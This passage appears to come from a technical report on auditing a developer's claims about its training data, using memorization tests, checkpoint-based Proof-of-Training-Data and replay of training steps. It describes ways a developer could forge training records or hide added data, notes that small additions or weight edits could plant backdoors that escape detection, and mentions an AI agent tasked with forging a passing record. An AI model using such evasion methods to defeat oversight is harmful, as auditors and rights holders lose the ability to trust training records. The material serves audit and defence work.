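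1. Hash the weights and compare the result with the record. A match rules out the possibility that the model learned the article in later fine-tuning.
2. Save the prompt and settings, and make sure that the prompt didn't supply the passage.
3. Run the same procedure on articles that the newspaper published after Fernhill's run. If the model also "recites" those, the procedure is faulty.
4. Search the declared corpus for the passage and for near-copies, such as the same agency report in another paper.
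5. Work out where else the model could have got the passage.

The checker can't search for a sentence using only the record's hashes, and a fresh download of the corpus might lack the page that contained the passage. The checker therefore needs Fernhill's own copy, which they can check against the hashes. If Fernhill wants to keep it private, trusted hardware could run an agreed search program over the corpus, hash each document as it reads it, and sign the result. The checker would then be trusting the same kind of hardware for the search result as for the record.

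Searching only for exact copies could lead to a false accusation. Some researchers have concluded that extraction is unreliable evidence because models can complete passages that their developers held out of training. Cooper and colleagues reply that those researchers did not account for near-copies elsewhere in the training data. Their own definition of membership allows a chosen number of small differences. The checker should also look for shorter pieces of the passage, in case two declared pages each quote half of it.

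#### Quotations and other models

If the search finds nothing, the completeness claim is in serious trouble, but the newspaper still can't be sure that Fernhill used its archive. The passage might have another source:

| Where the model got the passage | Completeness claim | Claim that Fernhill excluded the archive |
|---|---|---|
| A secret copy of the archive | False | False |
| An undeclared page that quotes the article | False | Could be true |
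| A declared page that quotes the article | Could be true | Could be true |
| Another model's writing, included in the declared corpus | Could be true | Could be true, though the newspaper may disagree |
| Another model's weights, used as the starting point | False, along with the origin claim | Misleading at best |

A thorough search should reveal the declared page or the other model's writing, because the passage would be in the corpus as text.

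A model may have learned a famous passage from other texts that quote it. The 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues included Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. Given passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the model could reproduce only four small parts of the book, including a quotation from the King James Bible and one from a speech by Barack Obama. The newspaper should therefore collect passages from across its archive. Other websites may well have quoted a prize-winning investigation, but they are unlikely to have quoted dozens of old council reports.

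The article might also have reached Fernhill's model through synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote. Another developer's model might have memorized the article and repeated it in text that Fernhill then trained on. If Fernhill's program generated that text during the run and never recorded it, the search would miss it. The completeness claim would still be false, but Fernhill might never have had a copy of the archive.

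In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another, the "teacher", sometimes using the teacher's token probabilities as well as its text. Those probabilities could carry traces of memorized wording that no declared document contains, though it is unclear how often whole passages would survive. The checker could read the attested code for signs that it loads a second model or a file of probabilities, and could test whether any likely teacher reproduces the same passage. If none does, distillation becomes a less plausible explanation, though the teacher could be a private model.

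The reconstruction test might help identify a teacher model. Yin and colleagues used reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote in answer to a set of questions. In the experiment on distillation from DeepSeek-R1, their method reached an AUC of 0.984. The method may have detected the teacher's style more than individual texts, but style would be enough to identify a teacher.

### When nothing comes out

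Reciting a long passage is evidence that a model memorized it, but *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) warns that a failed attempt to extract text doesn't imply that the model memorized nothing. For example, several of the 14 models studied had trained on the novel *Sandman Slim*, yet none yielded as much as 0.4% of it, whether the cut-off for counting a passage was a 1%, 10% or 50% chance of the model producing it. Even the largest Llama 3.1 model in the study could produce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3.

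A checker with the weights can look for fainter traces, because they can compute the probability of a passage without waiting for the model to write it. Cooper and colleagues did this for *The Da Vinci Code*, using the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model and a newer book by the same author for comparison. Passages covering 68.5% of the older book were more likely than any passage of the newer book's own prose. But a person making 100,000 attempts per passage could extract only 12.3% of the older book, and the least likely of the memorized passages would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. The same method found almost no sign of *Killer Instinct*, another book from the training data. Only one of its passages passed the cut-off.

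Suppose the newspaper tries one passage from each of its 10,000 articles and the model reproduces none of them. The strength of this evidence depends on how often Fernhill's model would reproduce a passage from an article it had trained on. If the rate were 0.7%, about the same as OLMo 2's on Wikipedia, and Fernhill had used the whole archive, the newspaper should have found about 70 passages. Finding none would then be strong evidence that Fernhill hadn't used all of it. But the rate could be much lower, because Fernhill's model is less than a quarter the size of that OLMo model and much of Wikipedia is copied across the web. At a hundredth of the rate, the newspaper would have about an even chance of finding nothing even if Fernhill had used the whole archive. If the newspaper had initially put the probability of that at 50%, it should lower it only to about 33%.

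If Fernhill had used just 10 of the articles, the newspaper would have a 93% chance of finding nothing even at the higher rate. Finding nothing should then lower its suspicion only from 50% to about 48%.

The checker can't do this calculation for the completeness claim, because they don't know what Fernhill might have added or how often the model would recite it. They could also fail to recognize training data when the model recites it. If Fernhill had trained on a private collection of emails and the model recited one in full, a checker who had never seen the email would have nothing to match it against.

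## Proof-of-Training-Data: memorization tests on saved checkpoints

Tests on the final weights look for traces of documents that the model may have last trained on hundreds of billions of tokens earlier. If Fernhill also handed over the checkpoints it saved during training, a checker could measure the loss on a document just before and just after the model trained on it. The trace should be near its largest in the second measurement, and the first shows how hard the document already was for this model.

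In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) measured how much the timing of a memorization test matters. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights and compared checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, sampling only about 100 passages from each stretch of training. They detected memorization of every stretch at the checkpoint that followed it, but by the end of the first pass through the data, memorization of many stretches was too weak to detect statistically.

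### The prover and the verifier

Choi and colleagues used this short-lived trace to check a developer's account of its training run, in a method they named Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer, or "prover", gives an auditor, or "verifier", a transcript of the run containing the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier should accept almost every honest transcript and reject almost every false one, using far less computation than repeating the run.

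Proof-of-Training-Data grew out of proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme in which a developer shows that it owns a model by producing the checkpoints from its training. Proof-of-learning only has to stop cheats who use less computing power than the original training took. Proof-of-Training-Data also has to stop a developer who has already done the real training run and is willing to use more computing power to make a convincing forgery.

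The preprint by Choi and colleagues names two conditions that a transcript must meet:

- **Uniqueness:** the developer can't find a different dataset that would honestly have led to the same final weights.
- **Faithfulness:** if the checkpoints didn't come from training on the declared data, the verifier can tell.

Fernhill would break uniqueness if it passed off a finished model as its starting weights, the trick described earlier. A rule about random seeds is meant to prevent this. Fernhill would break faithfulness if it made up checkpoints to match a false list of documents, which memorization tests are meant to catch. Choi and colleagues offer both remedies as heuristics and don't prove that every forgery would fail.

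### The memorization score and its jump

The memorization score of a document $d$ at a checkpoint with weights $W$ is

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out documents} - \text{loss on } d$$

The jump is the change in this score from one checkpoint to the next:

$$\Delta M = M(d, W_i) - M(d, W_{i-1})$$

Suppose that, according to the transcript, Fernhill's model trained on an article about the Lindmoor clock between checkpoints 11 and 12.

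| | Checkpoint 11 | Checkpoint 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on held-out documents | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| Loss on the article | 3.40 | 3.31 |
| Memorization score | −0.40 | −0.33 |

The loss on the article fell by 0.09 between the two checkpoints. General improvement, measured on the held-out documents, accounts for 0.02 of that, so the jump is 0.07. Because the article is harder to predict than average, a test based only on low loss would have classified it as a non-member at both checkpoints.

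Lesci and colleagues use essentially the same calculation, which economists call "difference in differences". It requires only that, without training on either group of documents, the average loss on both would have changed by the same amount, so one group can be harder than the other. This condition is much easier to meet than the close matching that dataset inference needs, but it could fail if the model was improving faster on one kind of text than on another.

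One document's jump is still noisy, so the verifier pools many documents. To check the recorded order, Choi and colleagues take the median jump across documents from the whole corpus, then count how many documents from the declared segment (the stretch of data between two checkpoints) have a larger jump. If the segment had no special connection to the checkpoint, each document would have a 50% chance of exceeding the median. If 65 out of 100 exceed it, the p-value is about 0.002.

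This test can place a document in a segment, but it can't determine the document's position within that segment. The developer therefore has to save at least two checkpoints per pass for the test to detect anything about the order of the documents.

### Estimating how much was skipped

Comparing average losses can show that Fernhill used many of its declared documents, but skipping a few would barely change the average. Choi and colleagues look instead at the documents with the smallest jumps. Very few documents that the model trained on should have jumps this small, so finding many suggests that the model never trained on some of the segment.

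The verifier finds the cut-off below which, say, 10% of held-out documents fall, then computes

$$B = \frac{\text{share of the segment's documents below the cut-off}}{\text{share of held-out documents below the cut-off}}$$

Suppose Fernhill trains on a whole segment and 0.5% of the segment's documents fall below the cut-off. Then $B$ is 0.5/10, or 5%, so the verifier can conclude that Fernhill skipped at most about 5% of the segment.

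Now suppose Fernhill secretly skipped 30% of the documents, chosen at random. The skipped ones behave like held-out documents, so 10% of them fall below the cut-off, compared with 0.5% of the rest. The share for the whole segment is

$$0.3 \times 10\% + 0.7 \times 0.5\% = 3.35\%$$

and $B$ rises to 33.5%. The skipped documents alone contribute 30 percentage points, and the others can only add to that, which is why $B$ is an upper bound on the share that Fernhill skipped.

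A low value is therefore good evidence for the inclusion claim, but a high value doesn't show that Fernhill skipped anything. If a model memorizes so little that 6% of the documents it trained on fall below the cut-off, $B$ will be 60% even if the developer is honest. Choi and colleagues treat a high value as a reason to retrain the segment from the previous checkpoint and compare the results.

The bound can also be too low. Sampling error put it slightly below the true figure in some of the paper's experiments. More seriously, the derivation assumes the developer skipped documents at random. If Fernhill skipped only pages with near-copies elsewhere in the same segment, the model would improve on the skipped pages anyway, and few of them would fall below the cut-off. Repeating the calculation for each source would catch some selective skipping, but probably not this kind.

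### A random seed made from the data

Memorization tests can't enforce uniqueness, because a forger might actually run the training that a false transcript describes. Fernhill could choose starting weights close to its finished model, or design documents that push the weights towards it. Reordering ordinary documents can also steer training. All these methods depend on controlling the starting weights or knowing what the weights will be when the model reaches a given document.

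Choi and colleagues take away that control by computing the random seed from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ r\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the documents, $\circ$ joins strings end to end, and $r$ is a 32-bit number that the developer picks, which lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. One public program generates the starting weights from the seed, and another generates the order of the documents from it.

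Suppose three documents have the hashes a3, 7f and c0, and the developer picks the value 05 (real hashes are much longer). Hashing "a37fc005" might give the seed 9e, which sets the starting weights and puts the documents in the order 2, 3, 1. If the developer changes one comma in document 2, its hash might become 1b. Hashing "a31bc005" might then give the seed 41, which produces different starting weights and the order 3, 1, 2.

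A forger who adjusts a document to steer the weights therefore also changes the whole training run that the adjustment was designed for. Limiting $r$ to 32 bits adds less protection than it might seem to, because adding a space to any document also produces a new seed. The scheme relies instead on there being no known way to find a useful seed except by trying them one at a time.

Choi and colleagues argue informally that a forger is extremely unlikely to find random starting weights that happen to lead to the finished model. The units within a layer of a neural network can swap places without changing what the network computes, and even ten units have about 3.6 million arrangements. Each arrangement of the starting weights is equally likely and leads to a matching arrangement of the final weights. If these final arrangements are far apart, a random start has very little chance of ending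 near any particular one. Choi and colleagues leave open exactly when the final arrangements are far apart. The argument fails for simple linear models, for example, because every start leads to nearly the same weights.

The same seed can be used to choose the held-out set, by reserving the last documents in the shuffled order. Dataset inference usually lacks such a random split.

Fernhill's record lists a hash for each document, so an outsider could recompute a seed of this kind without seeing any of the text. But the rule has to be in place before training starts. For Fernhill's existing model, the record only lists the seeds that were used, and nothing can now tie them to the data.

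Deriving the seed from the data also doesn't prevent Fernhill from inserting undeclared batches between the declared ones.

### The experiments and their cost

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one pass through the dataset. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so each segment between checkpoints held about 490 million tokens. They also used published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, for which the order of the training data is public.

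On average, the memorization score for a segment of GPT-2's training data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, then gradually declined. The pattern disappeared when the checkpoints were compared with a random order of the data. It also appeared in another GPT-2 model trained for two passes, with the data reshuffled in between.

GPT-2 trained on about 71 tokens per weight, more than the 43 for Fernhill's model. A jump visible at that ratio doesn't depend on the model having unusually little training data.

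The tests are cheap because the verifier can sample 1% of the data. For each segment, the verifier computes losses on the sampled documents at two checkpoints, on an equally large held-out sample, and on an equally large sample from the whole corpus. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as a training step on the same text, so the total is

$$4 \times 1\% \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.3\%$$

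of the cost of training. That is about a ten-thousandth of the cost of running LiRA with 128 full-sized reference models. It leaves out hashing the data and retraining any suspicious segments.

### Skipped data and invented checkpoints

To simulate skipped data, Choi and colleagues left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment while training GPT-2. Using 1% of the data, they computed the bound for 20 random samples. The bound was close to zero for honest training and consistently higher when they had skipped data, even when they had skipped only 5%.

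The bound was also tight for the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, but not for the 70-million-weight model. For the 1-billion-weight model, the bound was still only about 5% for honest training when checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart. A developer might therefore not need to store many more checkpoints than it would keep anyway.

They also tried two ways of faking checkpoints. One was to join two GPT-2 training runs, switching from the first to the second after the ninth checkpoint. A developer could do this to hide what the second run had trained on before the switch. The weights moved unusually far at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data segments from before it.

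Missing memorization is a useful sign only if a model trained as claimed would have memorized those segments. In the Pythia models that Lesci and colleagues studied, older traces of memorization faded and then levelled off after about 25,000 steps, but the smallest model retained no detectable trace. So this sign should work better for a model the size of Fernhill's than for a very small one.

A forger can avoid the sudden movement in the weights by inventing intermediate checkpoints, each a weighted average of the weights on either side of the gap. The held-out loss then changes smoothly, so the loss curve looks normal. But averaging doesn't train the model on anything, and the expected jumps in memorization were missing in both GPT-2 and the Pythia model with 1 billion weights. The forger could create these jumps by briefly training each invented checkpoint on the declared segment. Choi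 and colleagues suggest this would move the weights far enough to attract suspicion, though they didn't test it.

### Why extra data leaves the test unchanged

Undeclared data is much harder to find. Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text to one segment of GPT-2's training, and in a separate experiment added 5% more text from GitHub. In both cases, the memorization test gave the same results as it did for honest training. The model had trained on all the declared documents, so the scores for those documents still jumped. The verifier had no list of the extra documents to test.

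Two other checks did detect the alteration. The weights moved further than usual during the altered segment, because the model had taken more steps or learned from an unfamiliar kind of text. Retraining the segment on only the declared data also produced weights that differed from the reported checkpoint by more than hardware noise could explain. In a similar experiment on the smallest Pythia model, retraining revealed an addition of only 1/32, or about 3%.

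Retraining everything would defeat the purpose, so the verifier needs some way to choose segments. This leads to a series of moves and countermoves:

| What the developer does | How the verifier might notice |
|---|---|
| Adds a lot of data to one segment | The weights move unusually far |
| Adds data and drops an equal amount of declared data | The bound on skipped data rises |
| Adds data evenly to every segment | No segment stands out, but retraining a few at random should reveal it |
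| Adds a modest amount of data to a few segments | Probably won't notice |

Choi and colleagues acknowledge the gap in the last row. The memorization test couldn't reliably detect added data when Liu and Sharma ran it as a baseline for their own method.

The newspaper's archive falls into this gap. If Fernhill divided its run into 18 segments and put all 10,000 articles into one of them, they would make up about 0.05% of that segment's documents, roughly a seventieth of the smallest addition in these experiments. Checkpoints are therefore far more useful for checking Fernhill's inclusion claim than its completeness claim.

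#### Testing a known archive

The verifier can only look for texts that someone has named, and the newspaper can name its articles. An auditor with Fernhill's checkpoints could measure how the average loss on the archive changed during each segment, and compare this with the change on similar news that Fernhill had held out of training. Choi and colleagues don't test this extension of their method.

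If Fernhill had trained on the whole archive in one segment, the loss on all the articles should drop in that segment and then rise partway back. A difference in style or date between the archive and the comparison texts would be unlikely to cause that pattern by itself. Training on a rival's coverage of the same events might cause it, so the auditor would also have to check which related documents the record lists for that segment. If Fernhill had spread the articles evenly across the run, no segment would stand out, and the evidence would be much weaker.

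### Does the jump survive in larger models?

Lesci and colleagues appear to have published the largest measurement of the jump across a whole training run, on a Pythia model with 12 billion weights. They found that larger models memorized more and retained it for longer. The pattern over time was similar enough across model sizes that they could predict it for the largest model from one with 410 million weights. A regulator could therefore train a small model with Fernhill's recipe to learn roughly what a genuine set of checkpoints should look like.

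Size may not be the only reason for the stronger effect. All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the smallest had over 4,000 tokens per weight and the largest about 25. Bergsma and colleagues found that traces in the final weights shrink as data per weight increases, and the same may be true of the jump. Fernhill's model has almost the same number of tokens per weight as the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, so the results should apply to it reasonably well. It is less certain that they apply to models trained on many trillions of tokens.

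Tests since 2025 fit the earlier findings but don't extend them to larger models. Bordt and Pawelczyk followed three batches through the training of their model with 1.5 billion weights. The probability the model gave each batch rose sharply right after training on it, and then much of the gain disappeared. In the Hubble experiments, Wei and colleagues checked models every 2,000 steps for memorization of texts they had inserted 256 times. Memorization rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended, and then declined. Potts studied an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights but followed only one inserted text. None of these studies tested the full procedure, and no study since 2025 seems to have measured the jump throughout the training of a model with more than 12 billion weights.

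The jump depends on the learning rate as well as the model's size. Lesci and colleagues found that it shrank as the learning rate fell. Choi and colleagues could hardly see it near the end of training in the smallest Pythia model, though it remained clear in the one with 1 billion weights. In an extreme case described by Bergsma and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 trained their 405-billion-weight model on sets of mathematics problems at the end of its run, but saw no improvement on such problems. This phase lasted only about three steps at a learning rate close to zero, so the model would have retained almost nothing from it. The last segment of a run could therefore fail a memorization test even if the developer reported its data truthfully.

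### Training that the method doesn't cover

For copyright disputes, the tests' most important limit is that they can miss small additions to the training data. This also matters for security, because a few documents may be enough to plant a back door, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A developer could also plant one by editing the weights directly, and Choi and colleagues say their tests can't detect edits that are small enough. They suggest that a developer might hide larger changes by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported, but leave this for others to test.

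To compute the data-derived seed, the developer must have all the data before training begins. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts at a task and learns from how well they score, so most of the training text doesn't exist at the start. Online learning has the same problem because data keeps arriving during training. If the data arrives in large blocks, the developer can compute a new seed for each block, but this doesn't help when each step depends on what the model has just written. The method could cover Fernhill's single pass over web text, but not a later stage of reinforcement learning.

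Fernhill would also have to let the verifier use its data, code and checkpoints, which it may want to keep secret. Choi and colleagues suggest that Fernhill could hand over only hashes at first, then supply the files on a secure cluster where the checks run. To retrain a segment, the verifier would need hardware similar enough to Fernhill's to reproduce the result closely.

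## Replaying recorded steps: could other data have produced the same weights?

Retraining a segment, called replay, is the most direct check on a training record, and it exposed the added data in the GPT-2 experiments. The verifier loads the weights from before a recorded step, trains on the recorded batch, and compares the result with the weights the developer recorded afterwards. Replay assumes that a different batch would have produced different weights. If two datasets can lead to the same weights, no test on the weights can show which one the developer used.

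### Why different data could give the same step

A training step averages the weight changes from all the documents in a batch, and different batches can produce the same average. Suppose a model has only two weights. Document A would raise them by 1 and 3, and document B by 3 and 1, so training on both raises each weight by 2. Document C would raise them by 4 and 0, and document D by 0 and 4, so training on those two also raises each weight by 2. Someone who sees only the weights before and after the step can't tell which pair the developer used.

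Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that this is more than a curiosity. They were studying unlearning, which means removing a text's influence from a finished model, for example after its owner withdraws permission. If a batch contains $b$ texts drawn at random from some source, its average nudge $\bar g$ differs from the average $\mu$ for the whole source by

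$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar g - \mu \rVert^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{b}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the nudges from single texts vary. A batch 100 times as large is typically ten times closer to $\mu$, so two large batches from the same source have similar averages even if they share no texts. Thudi and colleagues proved that, with large enough batches, two separate datasets can almost certainly produce the same sequence of weights to within any tolerance the verifier chooses.

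They also tried this on a small model that recognizes handwritten digits. Their substitute batches reproduced single steps with errors below 0.0001, and of about 0.000001 for the largest batches. They concluded that a developer can't use the final weights, or even all the checkpoints, to prove that it left out a text. An auditor has to check how the developer carried out the training.

An exact match is trivial when two texts are identical, so the dispute is about texts that differ. If two newspapers print an agency report word for word, training on either copy gives the same weights. Thudi and colleagues compare this to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks, nobody can tell from the castle whose brick is in the wall.

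### Answering a membership finding with another record

Suppose a membership test flags one of the newspaper's articles, and Fernhill responds with a training record that omits the article but leads to almost the same weights. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, call such a record a "proof of repudiation". It is meant to show that Fernhill could have reached practically the same model without the article, which they argue is enough to raise a reasonable doubt in court. It doesn't show that Fernhill actually left the article out.

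Kong and colleagues reported valid records of this kind for at least 98.8% of the training images in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of small photographs. They counted a record as valid if the model it produced was very close to the original and membership tests gave the same results for both. The method failed for outliers (images unlike the rest of the data) because no other images in the dataset had a similar effect on the weights. Fernhill should therefore find it harder to produce a valid record that omits a planted random string than one that omits an ordinary news report.

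A forged record also shows only that other data could have produced the weights. If a regulator's canary ranks first among 1,000 possible strings, Fernhill might produce a record without it, but that record wouldn't explain why the string the regulator happened to draw ranks first. Repudiation is a greater threat to single-document tests, whose false positive rates nobody knows.

The timing of the record also matters, because a developer who writes it after a dispute begins can tailor it to the disputed text. Fernhill's record contains a hash of every document and the seed for their order, so Fernhill would have had to prepare any substitutes before the hardware signed the record. The substitutes would also have to fit the shuffled order. *zkUnlearner* (2025) treats a forger's control over how batches are sampled as one of two known routes to forgery and proposes a defence against each.

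### Telling a substitute from rounding error

Even an honestly recorded step may not replay exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in whatever order is fastest, and this order can change between runs.

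The differences build up quickly. In short tests for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two runs with the same starting model and seed had identical losses for the first two steps and different losses from the third, so repeating a whole run rarely gives the same weights. Replaying a few steps from a recorded starting point avoids most of this buildup, as *SciCheck* (2026) points out, and leaves only a little rounding noise. A forger would need a substitute batch whose error looks like that noise.

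Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reply that the verifier shouldn't accept any error. With the original software, hardware and seeds, a replay can match exactly, so they treat a mismatch as a sign of cheating. They prove that if certain conditions hold at a checkpoint, no other batch from the dataset could have produced exactly that step. A verifier can check these conditions on a real checkpoint, and they held at every checkpoint the team sampled, including some that earlier methods had classed as forgeable. The team also found that small errors in single steps grow during training into clear differences between the final models. Baluta has presented the test as a way for courts to resolve disputes over copyrighted training data.

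Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider a zero-error rule unrealistic when the verifier doesn't have the original hardware. They trained four models with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights on tables, images and film reviews, and replayed each step ten times. They measured error as the distance between the recorded and replayed weights, and compared the errors from honest replays with those from substitute batches.

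| Number format used in training | Largest error in an honest replay | Error when every example in the batch is a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | About 0.000001 | At least 10,000 times the honest error |
| 16-bit (float16) | 0.00007 | At least 10,000 times the honest error |
| 16-bit (bfloat16, which keeps fewer digits) | 0.0006 | About 100 times the honest error |

A verifier who knows the normal size of the noise could easily reject all of these substitutes. Substitution can be harder to detect when a forger replaces only one example and keeps the rest of the batch. In 32-bit training, the error ranged from about ten times the noise to nearly 100,000 times. In bfloat16, with batches of 100, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise. Substitution worked best for examples that the model already predicted well, because these barely affect the weights.

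This second case is closer to the newspaper's problem. If each of Fernhill's training steps used 4 million tokens, a batch would contain about 5,300 documents, and one article would contribute only a tiny part of the average. Developers also commonly train language models in bfloat16.

#### Choosing a tolerance

The verifier has to set a limit on the error they will accept. Suliman and colleagues found that replaying a step of the digit-recognition model on the same type of processor gave an error of about 0.00000001. On a different type, with settings meant to make the arithmetic repeatable, the error rose to 0.000001. A verifier who set the limit from tests on their own processor would reject an honest record made on the other type. Raising the limit a hundredfold would let that record pass, but it would also let a forger's record pass with larger errors. In bfloat16, if switching processors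 increased the noise by a similar factor, honest steps could produce errors as large as those from substitute batches.

Exact replay would make this choice unnecessary, and it has become more practical since Suliman and colleagues wrote. *Hawkeye* (2026) mentions that results can be made to match by turning off the hardware features that cause the variation, or by rounding intermediate results so that small errors don't accumulate. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports that all 2,100 steps it replayed, from fine-tuning models with 7 to 14 billion weights, matched in every bit. Making the arithmetic repeatable made each step take 9–11% longer in those runs. *OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, releases a model whose training steps anyone can replay exactly on ordinary hardware of a different type. No single machine could repeat the whole run, so many independent auditors each check some of the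 steps.

#### What nobody has proved

Exact replay rules out approximate substitutes, but a forger might find a different batch that gives exactly the same step. Suliman and colleagues proved that this is impossible for batches of one example in a simple class of neural networks. For larger batches, they proved there can be infinitely many exact substitutes if the examples may contain any numbers. The substitutes they constructed had pixel values that aren't permitted in valid images. They suspect that finding valid substitutes is computationally infeasible, but they haven't proved it.

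Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, give a reason to think that substitutes are rare. They consider all the data points whose nudge is within a distance $\epsilon$ of a given one. Under mild conditions, the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as

$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where $d$ is the number of values describing a data point and $r$ is the number of directions in which the data can change with little effect on the nudge. If $d-r$ is 100, a tolerance ten times stricter reduces the bound by a factor of $10^{50}$. A forger is therefore very unlikely to find a substitute by chance and would have to construct unusual data, which a statistical check might spot.

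These results don't settle whether other data could have produced the same weights in a language model. Text consists of separate tokens, so it has no direct counterpart to a volume of possible data points. The largest model that Suliman and colleagues tested on text had about 658,000 weights, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as Fernhill's.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma designed their system, Training Witnesses, so that the developer's own computer replays a small random sample of steps while training is under way. For each step, the system does the following:

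1. It records a short summary of the weights and of the update rule's running notes, along with a hash of the batch.
2. The developer's program carries out the step, and the system records summaries of the new weights and notes.
3. A random number computed from these entries decides whether to replay the step. The usual chance is 1%.
4. If the step is chosen, the system repeats it with the declared update rule and compares the results.
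5. It signs the entry, which includes a hash of the previous entry, and replaces the signing key.

The developer must commit to the result of a step before learning whether the system will replay it, so it can't choose to cheat only on steps that won't be checked. The chain of hashes prevents the developer from later changing or removing an entry unnoticed. Replaying steps immediately also saves storage. At four bytes per number, Fernhill's weights and the two running averages that AdamW keeps for each weight would take up 84 gigabytes, so saving them after each of 75,000 steps would take about 6,300 terabytes.

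The summary of the weights, called a sketch, ties the final model to the chain. Suppose that one row of a model has the weights 2, 5 and 1. The sketch multiplies them by fixed random numbers, say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, and adds the results to get 3.3. Changing only one weight changes this total, so a cheat would have to change at least two so that the effects cancel. If the sketch contains $l$ such totals for each row, hiding a change requires altering at least $l+1$ weights in that row. Anyone with the released weights can recompute the sketch and look for it in the chain.

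The system also fingerprints every run of tokens of a fixed length in the training data. These fingerprints would help the newspaper more than Fernhill's hashes of whole documents, because the newspaper could use them to find a passage from an article even if the copy had a different headline, though not to find a paraphrase.

#### Cost and detection

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the model with 2.02 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They measured time and memory on at most two graphics processors over about 100 million tokens, one three-thousandth of Fernhill's training data. They haven't shown what happens across the thousands of processors in a large run.

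They then added, removed or replaced training sequences at points spread evenly across a run. When the tampering was as extensive as other researchers have found necessary to poison a model, replaying 1% of the steps detected it almost every time. The detection rates closely matched the theory. Liu and Sharma chose replay over memorization tests because those tests can miss undeclared data, whereas an extra document changes the result of a replayed step.

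The sketch also detected random changes to the weights almost every time. In another experiment, Liu and Sharma changed a model's behaviour while trying to keep its sketch the same. The sketch still revealed every change that meaningfully affected the model's output.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. If a false step leaves the sketch and the running notes unchanged, the proof relies on the replay comparing one randomly chosen weight, so a developer who altered only a few weights would probably go undetected. This weakness matters more for direct edits to the model, because ordinary training on an extra document changes a large share of the weights.

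#### What the verifier has to trust

The developer controls the computer that runs the checks, so Liu and Sharma protect the code that signs entries by obfuscating it. They assume that the developer can't alter this code or copy its behaviour. Their proofs rely on a cryptographic method, but they replaced it with obfuscation to make the system faster. Running the code in trusted hardware might help, but it would bring back the weaknesses of attestation.

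No professional security firm has audited the system. Liu and Sharma asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a false record that would pass verification, and it hadn't succeeded after eight hours. A company protecting a valuable model could spend much longer and use better tools.

The system does not guarantee anything about the starting weights, so it can't rule out secret training before the run. To do so, the verifier would have to regenerate the starting weights from a recorded seed and compare them with the ones the run used.

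A replay also repeats whatever the declared code does, including anything harmful. Liu and Sharma limit the size of the update program so that it can't contain a large hidden dataset. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting code and data designed to fool partial replay is an open research problem.

### How many steps to replay

If a fraction $f$ of the steps are false and the verifier replays $k$ of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false step is

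$$1-(1-f)^k$$

This assumes that replaying a false step always exposes it. The same formula works for longer segments between checkpoints.

| Share of steps that are false | Chance that 22 replays catch one | Replays needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 22 |
| 1% | 20% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2% | About 2,300 |

Random replay can therefore catch extensive cheating with few replays, but it needs many more when only a small fraction of the steps were falsified. For a given fraction, the length of the run hardly matters. Twenty-two replays give a 90% chance of catching a developer who falsified a tenth of the steps, whether the run had 1,000 steps or a million.

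Training Witnesses replays a fixed share of the steps, so the chance of detecting false steps depends on how many there are. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, the check catches a single false step 1% of the time, at least one of 100 false steps 63% of the time, and at least one of 230 about 90% of the time. To stop developers from retrying until they pass by luck, Liu and Sharma register each attempt and count an abandoned run as a failure.

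For the newspaper, the chance of detection depends largely on how Fernhill distributed the articles across training steps. At 750 tokens each, all 10,000 would fill about two steps. If Fernhill trained on them in two undeclared batches, the system would have only a 2% chance of detecting them. If Fernhill added one article to each of 10,000 steps, the system would almost certainly replay at least one of those steps. But the replay would have to be exact, because rounding noise could easily hide the effect of one extra article among 5,300 documents.

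Checkpoint tests, by contrast, work best if Fernhill concentrated the archive in one part of the run. An auditor who found a drop in loss there could replay that whole segment instead of choosing steps at random across the run.

### What tests on the final weights still add

Outsiders can replay a training run only if the developer prepared for it or cooperates. Fernhill didn't use a system like Training Witnesses and has kept its checkpoints private, so nobody outside the company can replay its existing run. An outsider can still test the released weights for traces of the recorded training order, or check whether the model recites the newspaper's articles.

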